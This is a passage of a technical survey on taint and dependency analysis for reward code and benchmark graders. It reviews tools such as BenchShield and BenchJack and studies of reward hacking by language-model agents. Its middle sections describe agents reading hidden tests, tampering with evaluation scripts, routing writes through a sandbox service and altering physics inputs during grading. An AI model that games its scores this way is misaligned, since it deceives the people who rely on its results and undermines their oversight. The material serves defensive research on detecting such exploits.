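Chua, Wang and colleagues, in *One Engine To Serve ’em All*, learned rules for processor instructions by flipping one input bit at a time and watching the output. If I is the instruction, S the state before it, and flip(S, x) the same state with bit x inverted, then x influences output bit y when

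$$I(\text{flip}(S, x))[y] \neq I(S)[y]$$

A bitwise AND with zero always gives zero, so the other input has no influence, but two established tools with hand-written rules still passed on that input's label. Across millions of instructions, the learned rules agreed with three established tools 93.27% of the time, and most of the disagreements were cases where those tools labelled too much.

A few samples were enough because most instructions respond either to nearly every change in an input or to none. A contact test responds to some changes and not others. When the gripper is 30 cm from the cube, moving it 1 cm in any direction produces no contact, so rules learned from such states would miss the effect of position on contact. An engineer learning rules for `new_contacts` has to include states in which the gripper almost touches the cube.

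### Running time

How much a tracking tool slows a program down depends largely on how the tool observes it. Zhang and colleagues built tracking into the engine that runs JavaScript and measured a running time 1.85 times normal on 20 small packages. With tools that rewrite the source code before running it, programs took about 29 to 51 times as long as normal. For Python, *Anota* (2025) modifies the standard interpreter and reports an average slowdown of 10% with a label on every variable.

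A reward function that calls ManiSkill or Isaac Lab may also need tracking inside those libraries, which could slow it down much more. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) compared monitoring tools on 840 Python projects, and the slowdown from one of them, DynaPyt, became much worse when it also monitored third-party libraries.

Tracking branches slows the program more. Zhang and colleagues do not track them, and cite a slowdown of 36.7 times for an earlier browser tool that does.

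An engineer can reduce the slowdown by tracking only some steps. Suppose the reward function takes 10% of each step's time and tracking makes it 50 times slower. Tracking every step then makes training 5.9 times slower, but tracking one step in 100 adds only about 5% to training time. A bonus that the agent collects on 98 steps will probably show up in the sample over a few episodes, but one that occurs once in a thousand episodes probably won't.

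### Why a run-time monitor cannot replace a static check

Adding position labels to a dynamic tracker does not close the gap, even if speed is no concern. Here is the touch bonus written with an extra variable:

```python
paid = 1
tmp = 0
if env.touches >= 3:
    tmp = 1
if tmp != 1:
    paid = 0
return progress + paid
```

It pays exactly what the original pays. A tracker with position labels handles it like this:

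| | Count below 3 | Count of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | Skipped, so `tmp` stays 0 without a label | Runs, so `tmp` becomes 1 with the label touches |
| Second branch | Runs on an unlabelled condition | Skipped |
| `paid` | 0, no label | 1, no label |

Neither run reports the counter. With the original code, the same tracker at least reports the counter on the steps that pay the bonus.

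Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010) that better run-time rules cannot fix this. Their theorem covers flow-sensitive monitors, which let a variable's label change as the program runs, and assumes that the monitor examines neither the code ahead of the current line nor the code in a skipped branch. No such monitor can be sound without interfering with some program that a standard flow-sensitive static analysis accepts.

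The proof uses a program like the one above. Suppose a monitor does leave all those programs alone.

1. Replace `paid = 0` with `pass`. The function now always pays the bonus, so the static analysis accepts it and the monitor must too. When the count is 3 or more, the replaced line is in a skipped branch, so the monitor behaves the same way on the original program and accepts it.
2. Put that line back and replace `tmp = 1` with `pass`. This version never pays the bonus, so the static analysis accepts it as well. When the count is below 3, the replaced line is again in a skipped branch, so the monitor accepts the original program here too.

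The monitor therefore accepts the original program for every count, although the reward depends on the count.

A run-time tool can be sound if it rejects more programs. For example, the no-sensitive-upgrade check stops this program at `tmp = 1`. A read log reports the count in both runs, but it also reports a count that the code only prints. The theorem doesn't apply if every variable keeps one fixed label, and a sound monitor can then accept more programs than the static analysis does.

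### What unlabelled results guarantee

Label tracking without branches does guarantee something, which Schoepe and colleagues call explicit secrecy. Take one run of the reward function from a state s. Keep the assignments and the return value in the order in which they ran, and drop the branch tests. What remains is a straight-line program f_s, which can start from any state, even one that would have taken a different branch. The run satisfies explicit secrecy for a variable x if

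$$f_s(t) = f_s(t') \quad \text{for all states } t, t' \text{ that differ only in } x$$

For the step in the first table, the straight-line program is

$$f_s(t) = t.\text{last\_d} - \text{dist}(t.\text{cube}, t.\text{goal}) + 1$$

The touch count does not occur in it, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy for `env.touches` but not for `env.cube`. Schoepe and colleagues prove, for a small programming language and for simplified machine code, that if a tracker's check passes, the run satisfies explicit secrecy for the variables whose labels the check forbids. So a result without the touch count's label means that the count did not enter the arithmetic along the path the program took, but the count may still have affected which path that was.

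Under explicit secrecy, the output provably reveals nothing about the variable beyond what the branch decisions reveal. An array subclass should therefore also record the labels that reach `__bool__`.

Whether reward code satisfies explicit secrecy depends on how the code is written as well as on the reward it computes. If the designer writes the bonus as `(env.touches >= 3) * 1.0` instead of as a branch, the comparison becomes part of the arithmetic, and the same reward fails the test. An engineer can therefore rewrite branches as arithmetic before tracking, so that tracking also catches the variables in their conditions.

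Static analysis is sometimes more precise than run-time tracking. A run-time tracker rejects x − x because the result carries the label of x. Schoepe and colleagues built a static checker that passes expressions to an automated theorem prover, which can prove that x − x is always zero.

### Combining static and dynamic methods

Each method fails in a different way on the cube reward and on code like it.

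| Method | Finds `env.touches`? | What it can miss | What it can report wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with position labels | Yes | Calls it cannot resolve, effects of compiled code | Branches that never run, separate variables under one label |
| Read log | Yes, at any count | Code that did not run, reads that bypass the log | Values that the code reads but does not use |
| Arrays with labels | Only if they record branch tests | Code that did not run, values converted to plain numbers | Values that cancel out |
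| NaN poisoning | Only from a count of 3, by comparing rewards | Comparisons, some clipping | Values that cancel out, terms with zero weight |
| Re-running with a change | Only if the change crosses 3 | Changes that nobody tried | Nothing, with the state restored and the same random draws |

Russo and Sabelfeld describe a monitor that combines the two approaches. When a branch condition has a label, the monitor scans the skipped side and, at the end of the branch, adds the label to every variable assigned there. In the rewritten bonus, a count below 3 skips `tmp = 1`, but the monitor still labels `tmp`. The second condition then has the counter's label, and so does `paid`. A count of 3 or more skips `paid = 0`, so the monitor labels `paid` directly. When a condition has no label, as with a configuration setting, the monitor follows only the side that runs. In Python, the scan has to follow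 function calls and aliases in the skipped code, so it has the same difficulties there as static analysis.

Engineers can also combine separate tools without building a monitor. They can record a run of LeggedGym-Ex to see which reward methods one configuration calls. Given those calls, a static analysis can cover both sides of every branch inside the methods and list the variables they read. Engineers can then re-run the reward with changed values to confirm that it depends on some of those variables.

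A person has to read the code to check the remaining variables. In the old *Ant*, static analysis and a read log both list the torso height, but with the default settings, changing the height never changes the step's reward. The engineer can prove this from the "or" in the reward code, but not by testing more heights.

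## What happened when taint analysis was applied to real scoring code?

In the scoring code of language-model agents, the variables are files, running processes and network resources. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which it can run commands and edit files. A grader then examines the result and reports a score, which is the sink. Suppose the agent has to fix a bug in a program. The parts correspond to the cube example like this:

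| Cube example | Bug-fixing task |
|---|---|
| `env.cube`, which the agent has to change | The program's source files |
| `env.goal`, which only a reset changes | The hidden tests |
| `env.touches`, which the agent can push up | A results log that both the agent and the tests can write |
| The returned reward | The score that the training system or leaderboard records |

A useful analysis has to accept the flow from the agent into the source files, as an endorsement does. It should report flows from the agent into the log and from the hidden tests to the agent. BenchShield, the tool that Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, checks for both.

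### Four labels and seven dimensions

BenchShield turns a task's files and the settings of the system that runs it into a graph. The nodes are resources and components such as files and programs, and the edges are operations that one node can perform on another. Four kinds of label start in this graph:

- agent control, for what the agent can write
- protected information, for hidden tests and answers
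- failure, for crashes, timeouts and malformed output
- stale state, for what an earlier run left behind

The labels follow the edges through a fixed order of phases: set-up, the agent's work, the handoff of its submission, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback. The analysis tracks the phase because whether a flow exists can depend on timing. For example, the agent can read hidden tests that are in the sandbox from the start, but not tests that enter only after it has stopped.

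Zheng and colleagues sort the forbidden flows into seven dimensions of integrity:

| Dimension | Who writes | Who reads |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The task's author writes hidden tests or answers | The agent |
| Authority | The agent changes files or settings that belong to the grader | The grader |
| Handoff | The agent leaves something outside its declared submission | The grader |
| Reward provenance | Something outside the grader's control writes a score | The program that collects the score |
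| Failure handling | A crash, a timeout or malformed output | The grader, which counts it as a pass |
| Release and reset | The grader writes private logs, or an earlier run leaves files | The agent, or a later run |
| Semantic adequacy | The agent submits something permitted | The grader, which accepts it although it does not do the task |

BenchShield can trace all of these except semantic adequacy, which depends on what the task is meant to test. It records semantic adequacy as a question for review.

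The declared handoff works like a conditional endorsement. The agent may submit the files that the task names, but content that the grader will execute keeps the agent's label until a rule extracts or cleans it. For example, the submission that disabled a trusted check contained source code in the proof language Lean, and the agent's label passed from that code into the rebuild that decides the score. BenchShield therefore reports the handoff as too loose. It doesn't flag the source of the score, because the trusted grader still produced it.

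A task's author can state the role of each resource, for example that a file of correct answers belongs to the grader. Leaving a file off this list does not hide it, because BenchShield keeps everything it has discovered and reports the omission. Zheng and colleagues also require that at least one honest route to a solution remain open, because otherwise a task that forbade everything would count as safe.

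A parser can't always determine whether a set-up file contains an answer, or whether a line of the grader turns an error into a success. BenchShield gives these questions to language models, which must cite evidence from a fixed copy of the task's files. The models may add labels and edges, but they can't delete anything the parser found, approve a crossing or issue a verdict. A model's mistaken addition may therefore cause a false alarm, but it can't hide a flow the parser found. If the parser can't find a flow, BenchShield still depends on a model to find it.

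The phases and the six structural rules also have a formal model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. Zheng and colleagues used a model checker to search the model's states for violations. This search tests the rules but not the sandbox, where BenchShield trusts the operating system to enforce the permissions it reports.

### BenchJack's 219 flaws

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different method to search for the same kinds of flaw in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through a benchmark, a set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. The agent maps where a tested model's output enters the grader, checks the code for eight classes of flaw, and then tries to build an exploit that scores highly without doing any task. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, and its exploits reached nearly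 full marks on nine of them.

Most of the classes describe an information flow. In an isolation failure, the agent writes to an environment that the grader shares. In another class, the agent can read answers shipped with the benchmark's tests. A grader may also run the agent's text as code, pass it to a language-model judge that treats it as instructions, or trust a result that the agent's code could have written. Weak string matching and gaps in the grading logic concern how the grader handles input it is supposed to read. Excessive permissions seldom break a benchmark on their own, but they enable the other flaws.

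SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, does not isolate its tests from the agent's changes, because both share one container. Before grading, the benchmark restores a listed set of test files but leaves other files the agent created, and the test program reads some of those. A taint analysis would have to know which files the test program loads automatically, much as an analysis of LeggedGym-Ex has to know which reward methods the configuration selects.

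BenchJack's coding agent can use static tools, including Semgrep rules, an analyser for container settings and a script that maps trust boundaries from the parsed code. Wang and colleagues use these rules to speed up the audit, and say that fixed rules cannot replace it because they cover logic errors and manipulated judges poorly. A simple search finds every place where a grader calls `eval`, but it matches a call on one of the benchmark's own constants as readily as a call on the agent's answer. Only an analysis that follows labels can distinguish the two.

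Pattern rules can still stop simple mistakes before training. *CUA-Gym* (2026) has language models write reward scripts for desktop tasks and rejects scripts that match a list of forbidden patterns. One early script set a flag to true and then awarded 0.5 because the flag was true. Another awarded 0.3 if a spreadsheet existed, without opening it. A dependency analysis would catch the first script without a list, because that part of the score depends on no file. For the second, it would show that the 0.3 depends on whether the spreadsheet exists but not on its contents.

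### How many known exploits did static analysis find?

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on runs in which people had already identified the exploits. To build this set, they started from more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. They kept only runs with complete records, and three annotators reviewed each one independently. Of the resulting 456 judged runs, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, meaning that the agent tried to raise its score by a route the task did not intend. The collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited, so the 69% does not estimate how often agents cheat.

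The 314 runs contained 419 separate exploits, many of which chained several flows together. The chains usually began with the agent reading something protected or changing something the grader owned, and ended where the score was collected or a failure was handled. Control of the grader's files led directly to an untrusted source for the score in 24 cases and to a failure that counted as a pass in 21. The agents typically did honest work first. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run, so checking only the starting state or the final answer would miss most of the activity.

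Zheng and colleagues then ran BenchShield and BenchJack five times each on the same task files with the same model, Claude Opus 5. BenchShield had no hand-written task descriptions. The table shows the share of the judged flows that at least one of a tool's five runs found.

| Benchmark | Tool | Right dimension | Right channel | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | BenchJack | 60% | 27% | 25% |
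| SkillsBench | BenchShield | 93% | 67% | 88% |
| ClawsBench | BenchJack | 94% | 56% | 94% |
| ClawsBench | BenchShield | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchJack | 48% | 16% | 23% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchShield | 80% | 43% | 77% |

"Right channel" means that the tool named the particular route the agent used. The whole-chain measure can count a chain without this. On ClawsBench, BenchShield recovered every chain but named the right channel for only 78% of the flows. The channel column matters most to an engineer who wants to know which file to fix, and on Terminal-Bench 3 it is 43%. A single run of the tool averaged 29%, worse than five runs together.

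The comparison also put BenchJack at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues switched off its exploit construction, which it normally uses to confirm flaws, and translated its eight classes into their own dimensions. Most of its findings had no counterpart after translation, often because they reported a capability, such as root access, without a path from it to the score, and such a capability may not matter. The comparison therefore shows that following flows works better than matching a catalogue when the goal is to name flows, but it doesn't show that BenchShield is the better auditor overall.

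The larger gap is that Zheng and colleagues' paper gives no false-alarm rate for the static analysis, in either the main text or the appendices. A tool that reported all seven dimensions for every task would score 100% in the first column, so the recall figures don't measure how much work the reports would create. The corpus is poorly suited to measuring false alarms because 178 of its 189 tasks had at least one known exploit. That would require tasks that people had examined and found clean.

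In one miss on SkillsBench, an agent without permission to write to the results folder got a service belonging to the sandbox provider to write there instead. The grader rejected the file and the score was 0, but every benchmark on the same sandbox configuration has the same vulnerability. No analysis of the task's files could have found it, because the service appears in none of them. Analysis of the reward code would likewise miss the pushable blocks in REALab, which came between that code and the learning algorithm.

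### Did a particular run use the flow?

One task asked agents to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent downloaded the hidden labels, another built a method from the records, and both received full marks. To tell such runs apart, BenchShield records events in the system that operates the sandbox: which resource became visible to the agent, who changed what, what crossed the handoff, and where the score came from. It then issues one of four verdicts. "Checked" means that the run passed the checks, "VectorExposed" that a flow was open but the run shows no use of it, "AgentViolation" that the agent used or tried to use a forbidden flow, and "Inconclusive" that there was not enough evidence.

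Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks and tried to produce three kinds of run for each: an honest run with nothing exposed, an honest run on a task with an open flow, and a replay of a known exploit. Of the 180 combinations, 36 were impossible or would not start.

| Kind of run | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, nothing exposed | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, open flow | 37 | 3 | 10 |
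| Known exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 121 | 5 | 18 |

BenchShield reached a verdict for 126 of the 144 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. Counting the inconclusive runs as failures lowers the accuracy to 84%. No exploit received "Checked". BenchShield wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 honest agents that had an open flow available and received a verdict, which is the study's only false-alarm figure. An operator who uses the verdicts to disqualify runs would want a person to review the flagged ones first.

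For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome. On a separate sample of judged runs, its yes-or-no answers were right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest agents. The samples and the possible answers differ, so the gap between 36% and 96% doesn't cleanly measure how much the recorded events help. But a transcript omits facts needed for the verdict, such as which files the grader read.

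The event record is not always enough either. In another task, the agent had to write a program that plans walking, jumping and running movements for a two-legged robot, and the grader checked the movements against a physics model. While the grader was running the program, the program changed the masses in the robot's description file, which the physics check then read. Under the event record's rules, the change counted as the grader's because the grader was running the code. A language model that examined the submission attributed the change to the agent. A taint tracker would need to put the agent's label on everything the agent's code writes, whichever process runs that code.

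The events-only part of the check takes less than two minutes and needs no model. A verdict with the language-model auditors costs $5 to $10.

### Logging which files the code reads

A read log is a lighter run-time tool that works on files as well as simulator variables. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) applied one to agents that improve a machine-learning model by editing its code. The workspace holds the training script, the evaluation script and the test data. The score would be meaningless if the agent changed the evaluation script or if the training script read the test data. The log records every file the code opens, which script opened it and whether the file belongs to the training or the test data. The tool can also block the read.

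Scripted attacks were run under four combinations of two locks. With no locks, both the tampering and the test-data leak succeeded in every episode. Computing the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code stopped only the tampering, and refusing reads of the test data stopped only the leak. Using both locks stopped all the scripted attacks. Each lock stopped only one flow because the tampering depends on what the agent can write, while the leak depends on what its training code can read.

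Unscripted agents behaved differently, changing the evaluation script in half of the episodes and never reading the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to that script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The two models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, are also far weaker than current ones. The rates are therefore a poor guide to today's agents, although the effect of the locks should carry over.

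The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, but this was an easy test because the control agent made no edits. An agent that made legitimate improvements to the evaluation script would have been a harder test. In 11 of the control episodes, the reported score differed from the trusted one with no sign of tampering, and the detectors labelled these inconclusive. Locking the evaluation code lengthened unscripted agents' episodes by 25% to 31%.

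The log runs in the same process as the code it monitors, so it can miss a file that a separate program opens. Similarly, the proxy around the simulator object could miss reads by methods that ran on the original object.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants the flows in advance, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a run contained a hack. It gives 21 text games a simulated file system and hides files in it, such as the game's solution or the opponent's instructions. Reading one of these files counts as a hack, and other planted openings have similar automatic checks. On average, the twelve models tested triggered at least one of these checks in 17.2% of their runs. The method tests the agents rather than the scoring code, and it can't reveal a flaw that nobody planted. However, tasks with and without planted flows could be used to measure a static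 tool's false-alarm rate.

### What isolation removed

A benchmark's operator can also block flows without finding each one. Zheng and colleagues checked which of the 419 judged exploits each of several sandbox mechanisms would have prevented on its own. They counted a task as repaired on a dimension only if the mechanism removed every exploit of that kind.

| Mechanism | Effect on the tasks with a known exploit |
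|---|---|
| Running the grader in a separate environment | Repairs 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Achieves most of that effect on observation |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | Repairs about half on observation and authority |
| Making the task's files read-only | Repairs a third on authority |
| Restricting system calls | Repairs 2% |
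| Blocking the network | Repairs 2% |
| A fresh environment for each run, or resource limits | Repairs none |

No mechanism affected failure handling or semantic adequacy. Both depend on how the grader interprets its input, which is the same wherever the grader runs. A scoring function that gives full marks when an exception occurs will also do so on a separate machine. Isolation also failed to block some flows through permitted channels, such as instructions hidden in an allowed submission or answers in a mailbox that the agent had to search.

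These percentages come from tracing past exploits, not from rerunning agents with the mechanism in place. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark, the repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but a second audit found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had good isolation or structured output. Repeating the cycle up to three times brought that share below 10% on each of the four. Wang and colleagues concluded that patches cannot restore the boundary between agent and grader when the two share a process, so the problem is one of interface design.

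### Flaws that training found before reviewers did

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports how scoring code fared under reinforcement learning over a whole training run. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments they had audited beforehand. During training, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions every one to three days and merged 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments.

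The most common flaw was that the grader leaked some form of the reference answer to the agent. This happened in 60 environments, mostly through feedback text, metadata attached to a result, or error messages. Because these graders read the right files and computed the right score, an analysis with the score as its only sink would pass all 60. BenchShield's release dimension covers this case, and so does treating the observation as a second sink in a simulator.

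Zarov and colleagues write that many of the flaw classes first appeared in rollouts, the recorded sessions of the agent at work, and not in code review. They don't say how many, or report using taint analysis in the review, so the finding is more about people reading code than about tools. Zarov and colleagues searched the sessions for reads of the grader's files, and also ran two checks that don't require anyone to guess the flow beforehand. They looked for many sessions that ended on exactly the same score, and they reconstructed the work behind the best three sessions in each environment.

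Identical scores across many sessions revealed a flaw that involved no forbidden information flow. In one environment, the agent had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Every file the grader read was legitimate, but too many of its test cases expected an error. Zarov and colleagues fixed such flaws in 16 environments, mainly by giving credit only for results better than chance.

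How much a mechanism such as isolation helps depends on which exploit routes are already closed and on what the agents have learned to try. In the OpenSWE environment, agents could find the correct fix in the project's version history. After researchers removed it, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit obtained the project's code or the fix from a public website. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. In SWE-rebench V2, agents obtained 11 of the 19 full rewards through the network. Blocking the network repaired only 2% of the tasks in the BenchShield corpus, where most exploits used local files.

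Stricter checks introduced new errors. Zarov and colleagues list 23 environments with fixes for checks that blocked honest work or for results that the agent could not see. They advise using new run-time flags only for information until recorded sessions show how often the flags are wrong.

### Wrong answers that arrive by the permitted route

Flow analysis cannot check semantic adequacy, but for coding tasks we can estimate how often it fails. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write changes that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran the changes and compared their behaviour with that of the official fix. Of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 11 (22.4%) accepted a wrong change from Claude Sonnet 4. The share rose to 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well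 as the tests. In every case, the source files flowed into the tests and the tests into the score, as they do for a correct fix.

The same flaw appears in training data. Rajan examined 873 agent runs in a public training set, each included because its tests passed. In 169 runs, the code behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the bug report describes. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes and most of the others harmless.

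Checking the flags also showed that some were wrong. Sonnet 4 appeared to have broken 14 tasks, but on three of them its passing changes were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the official fix, 28 of its 91 supposed exploits turned out to be that fix. BenchShield's static reports have had no comparable check, so the share that are correct is unknown.

### No comparable study for physics simulators

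No published study appears to have run taint or dependency analysis on a collection of physics-simulator reward functions and counted the suspicious reads, though the closest work examines other parts of the problem.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's work from camera images. Robometer has no reward code to trace, so the researchers tested its dependence on the simulator's state by changing that state. The robot's task was to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's score raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of runs in which the robot failed by opening a different drawer, by 10.9 points. The researchers then took the final state of each run, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and scored newly rendered images. Training on this score raised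 success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Rendering the images again without moving anything did not fix the problem, so the reward had been responding to the positions of the unnamed objects.

This method is like the test that re-runs a reward function with some variables changed, but it uses the changed version as the reward. It resembles the path-specific objective because it removes any reward the robot gets for moving the wrong object. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawers because successful runs also nudge neighbouring drawers.

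*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) audited published simulators, comparing 350 pairs of releases of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo's Python package across eleven environments. It checks whether the same actions produce the same motion, so it would miss a fault in the reward alone, such as the one in Ant's healthy bonus. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) studies robot tasks written by language models and attributes failed ones to broken dependencies among state variables, reward terms and the events that end an episode. It aims to generate better tasks rather than audit existing rewards.

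The evidence on simulator rewards consists of individual cases, such as Ant's empty contact forces and AntMaze's early goal reset, which users and maintainers reported one at a time. There is no figure for how many published reward functions read a variable their designers would not endorse.

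## How can reward code be kept to a declared set of reads?

The tools described so far analyse existing reward code. A designer can instead write the code so that the read set is easy to see. If a reward function receives only the values it may use and cannot fetch any others, its inputs are its whole read set.

### The goal-based interface

Gymnasium-Robotics, the collection of robot tasks that includes AntMaze, goes part of the way. Under the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the observation is a dictionary with three entries: the ordinary observation, the desired goal, and the goal the robot has achieved so far. A separate function computes the reward from the two goals and a dictionary of extra information:

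```python
reward = env.compute_reward(achieved_goal, desired_goal, info)
```

The result must always equal the reward that `step()` returned. The same rule covers similar functions that recompute the two flags for ending an episode. The interface exists because some training methods recompute rewards for a different goal. Hindsight experience replay, for example, takes a failed delivery, treats the place where the cube ended up as the goal, and learns from the recomputed reward.

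In the cube example, the achieved goal is the cube's position and the desired goal is `env.goal`. If a designer adds the touch bonus to `step()` but not to `compute_reward`, the two rewards differ by 1 from the third tap on. Comparing them also exposes rewards that keep their own state, such as the original progress term, which returns 0 on a second call.

However, the comparison checks only the reward values, not which variables the function reads. `compute_reward` is a method of the environment, so it can read `self.touches` directly, and an immediate second call returns the same bonus. But suppose an engineer stores every step of the three-tap episode and recomputes the rewards at the end, when the count is 3. Steps 1 and 2 now receive a bonus that `step()` never gave, and hindsight experience replay would train on those wrong rewards.

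Reward code can get around even this test by using the `info` dictionary. The Farama Foundation allows `info` to hold extra values needed for the reward, including state derived from the simulation. A designer can store each step's count in `info["touches"]` and compute the bonus from it. Every comparison then passes, the function's signature stays the same, and three taps still earn 98. To find the read set, an analysis has to list the keys the function looks up and trace each one through the code that set it, as with `info["is_grasped"]` in ManiSkill.

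The values in `info` are supposed to be independent of the goal, but `last_d` is the cube's previous distance to the goal. Suppose the cube moves 2 cm straight towards the goal, from 0.32 m to 0.30 m away, and hindsight experience replay then makes the cube's new position the goal. The new distance is 0, so the progress term gives 0.32 for a movement of 0.02 m. Storing the cube's previous position instead lets the reward function compute the previous distance to the new goal, which gives the correct 0.02.

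### A read-only snapshot

A designer can replace the open dictionary with a fixed list of fields. Here is the cube reward rewritten in that form:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Snapshot:
    cube: tuple
    prev_cube: tuple
    goal: tuple
    touches: int

def reward(s):
    progress = dist(s.prev_cube, s.goal) - dist(s.cube, s.goal)
    bonus = 1 if s.touches >= 3 else 0
    return progress + bonus
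```

After each step, the simulator copies the four values into a new `Snapshot` and passes it to `reward`. `Snapshot` is frozen, so Python raises an error if the function tries to assign to one of its fields. The positions are tuples, which no code can change. A frozen object can still hold a writable NumPy array, and the function could overwrite its elements, so a designer who prefers arrays should copy them and mark the copies read-only.

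The table shows what happens to problems from earlier sections.

| Problem | With the snapshot |
|---|---|
| A second call in the same step returns no progress | Gone, because the same snapshot always gives the same reward |
| A saved position changes after the next physics step | Gone, because the snapshot holds copies |
| One reward term overwrites a record that another term reads | Gone, because the terms cannot write to the snapshot |
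| Three taps earn 98 | Remains, because `touches` is a declared field |
| The simulator moves the goal before it computes the reward | Remains, because the snapshot copies the new goal |
| MuJoCo fills the contact forces with zeros | Remains, because the snapshot copies the zeros |
| The agent gains by ending the episode early or late | Remains, although the end-of-episode test can take a snapshot too |

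The function could still get around the snapshot by importing the simulator module or reading a global variable. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) gives rules against this for programs that set the weights of game-playing neural networks. An automatic check allows imports only from listed modules such as `numpy` and `math`, and rejects `getattr`, `eval`, `exec`, `globals`, `open` and any name that starts with a double underscore. The program then runs in a separate process with almost no data. The rules are meant to stop accidental reads, so a determined attacker may get past them.

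A reward checker needs one more rule: the name `s` may appear only directly before a dot. This prevents the function from passing the whole snapshot to a helper or giving it a second name. Every read then appears in the text as `s.` followed by a field name, and the sets nest:

$$\text{dependences} \subseteq \text{fields named in the code} \subseteq \text{fields of the snapshot}$$

Rice's theorem still applies to the exact dependences, but a short program can always list the fields named in the code.

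### A check on every code change

Many software teams run automatic tests whenever someone proposes a change to the code. A reward check can be one of those tests. It compares the fields that the reward function names with a declared list, which also records why each field is there:

| Field | Can the agent change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `cube` | Yes | Moving the cube is the task |
| `prev_cube` | Yes | Needed for progress |
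| `goal` | No | Defines the task |

A basic version of the function that finds the reads takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def reads(function):
    tree = ast.parse(inspect.getsource(function))
    return {n.attr for n in ast.walk(tree)
            if isinstance(n, ast.Attribute)
            and isinstance(n.value, ast.Name)
            and n.value.id == "s"}
```

Suppose the reward starts out with only the progress term. The gripper rarely approaches the cube, so a designer adds the touch bonus and a `touches` field in the snapshot. The test now fails:

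```text
reward reads:  cube, goal, prev_cube, touches
declared:      cube, goal, prev_cube
undeclared:    touches
```

The designer can remove the bonus or add `touches` to the list with a reason. Either way, a colleague reviewing the change sees one line about one variable and can approve or reject it. If the colleague rejects it, the designer might reward the gripper for moving closer to the cube, with a progress term like the one for the cube and the goal. The test fails again because this term reads the gripper's position, and the colleague can approve that read. If the gripper starts 0.3 m from the cube, the term adds at most 0.3 over an undiscounted episode.

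The test should also cover the code that fills the snapshot, because a designer could use the touch count to compute an approved `success` field. The test can't detect a change in the simulator's behaviour, such as MuJoCo's empty contact forces.

A team with a large existing codebase can start without snapshots. Reward methods in LeggedGym-Ex take the whole environment as `self`, but a similar script can list every name that follows `self.` in each method. For the feet-air-time term, it finds six variables, two of which the term also writes. The script doesn't follow calls into other code. One of the framework's example terms compares the joint angles with `self.motion_loader.get_ref_dof_pos()`, and the script lists that call but not the variables the call reads.

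Checks like these can run quickly. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) audited 174 programs that a language model had written to control the rolling of hot steel. Each program receives the physical state as an argument and may use only `numpy` and `math`. The audit combines static analysis, automated theorem proving and randomly generated tests. It took a median of 0.05 seconds per program and proved key safety properties for all 174. Yet the program with the best score stalled under operating conditions outside its usual range, which the audit did not rule out because none of the audited properties required progress. A read check has the same limit, since it tests only what the designers thought to declare.

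### Rewards written by language models

When a language model writes the reward function, it also chooses which simulator variables the function reads. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. Its system gave GPT-4 a description of the task and part of the environment's source code, and prompted it to write reward functions. The system trained a policy with each candidate, scored the policies with the task's own measure of success, and prompted GPT-4 to improve the best candidate. The resulting rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

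The prompt asks for a function in TorchScript, PyTorch's older compiler format, with this kind of signature:

```python
def compute_reward(object_pos, goal_pos):
```

TorchScript rejects functions that use ordinary global variables, so a reward function can read only its arguments. GPT-4 must therefore declare every variable its reward function reads, but it also chooses those variables. The prompt requires only that each input exist in the environment. Ma and colleagues shorten the environment's source code to the part that computes the observation, but this part can mention privileged state. For a two-legged robot, it includes an array with all three of the torso's coordinates, although the policy observes only the height.

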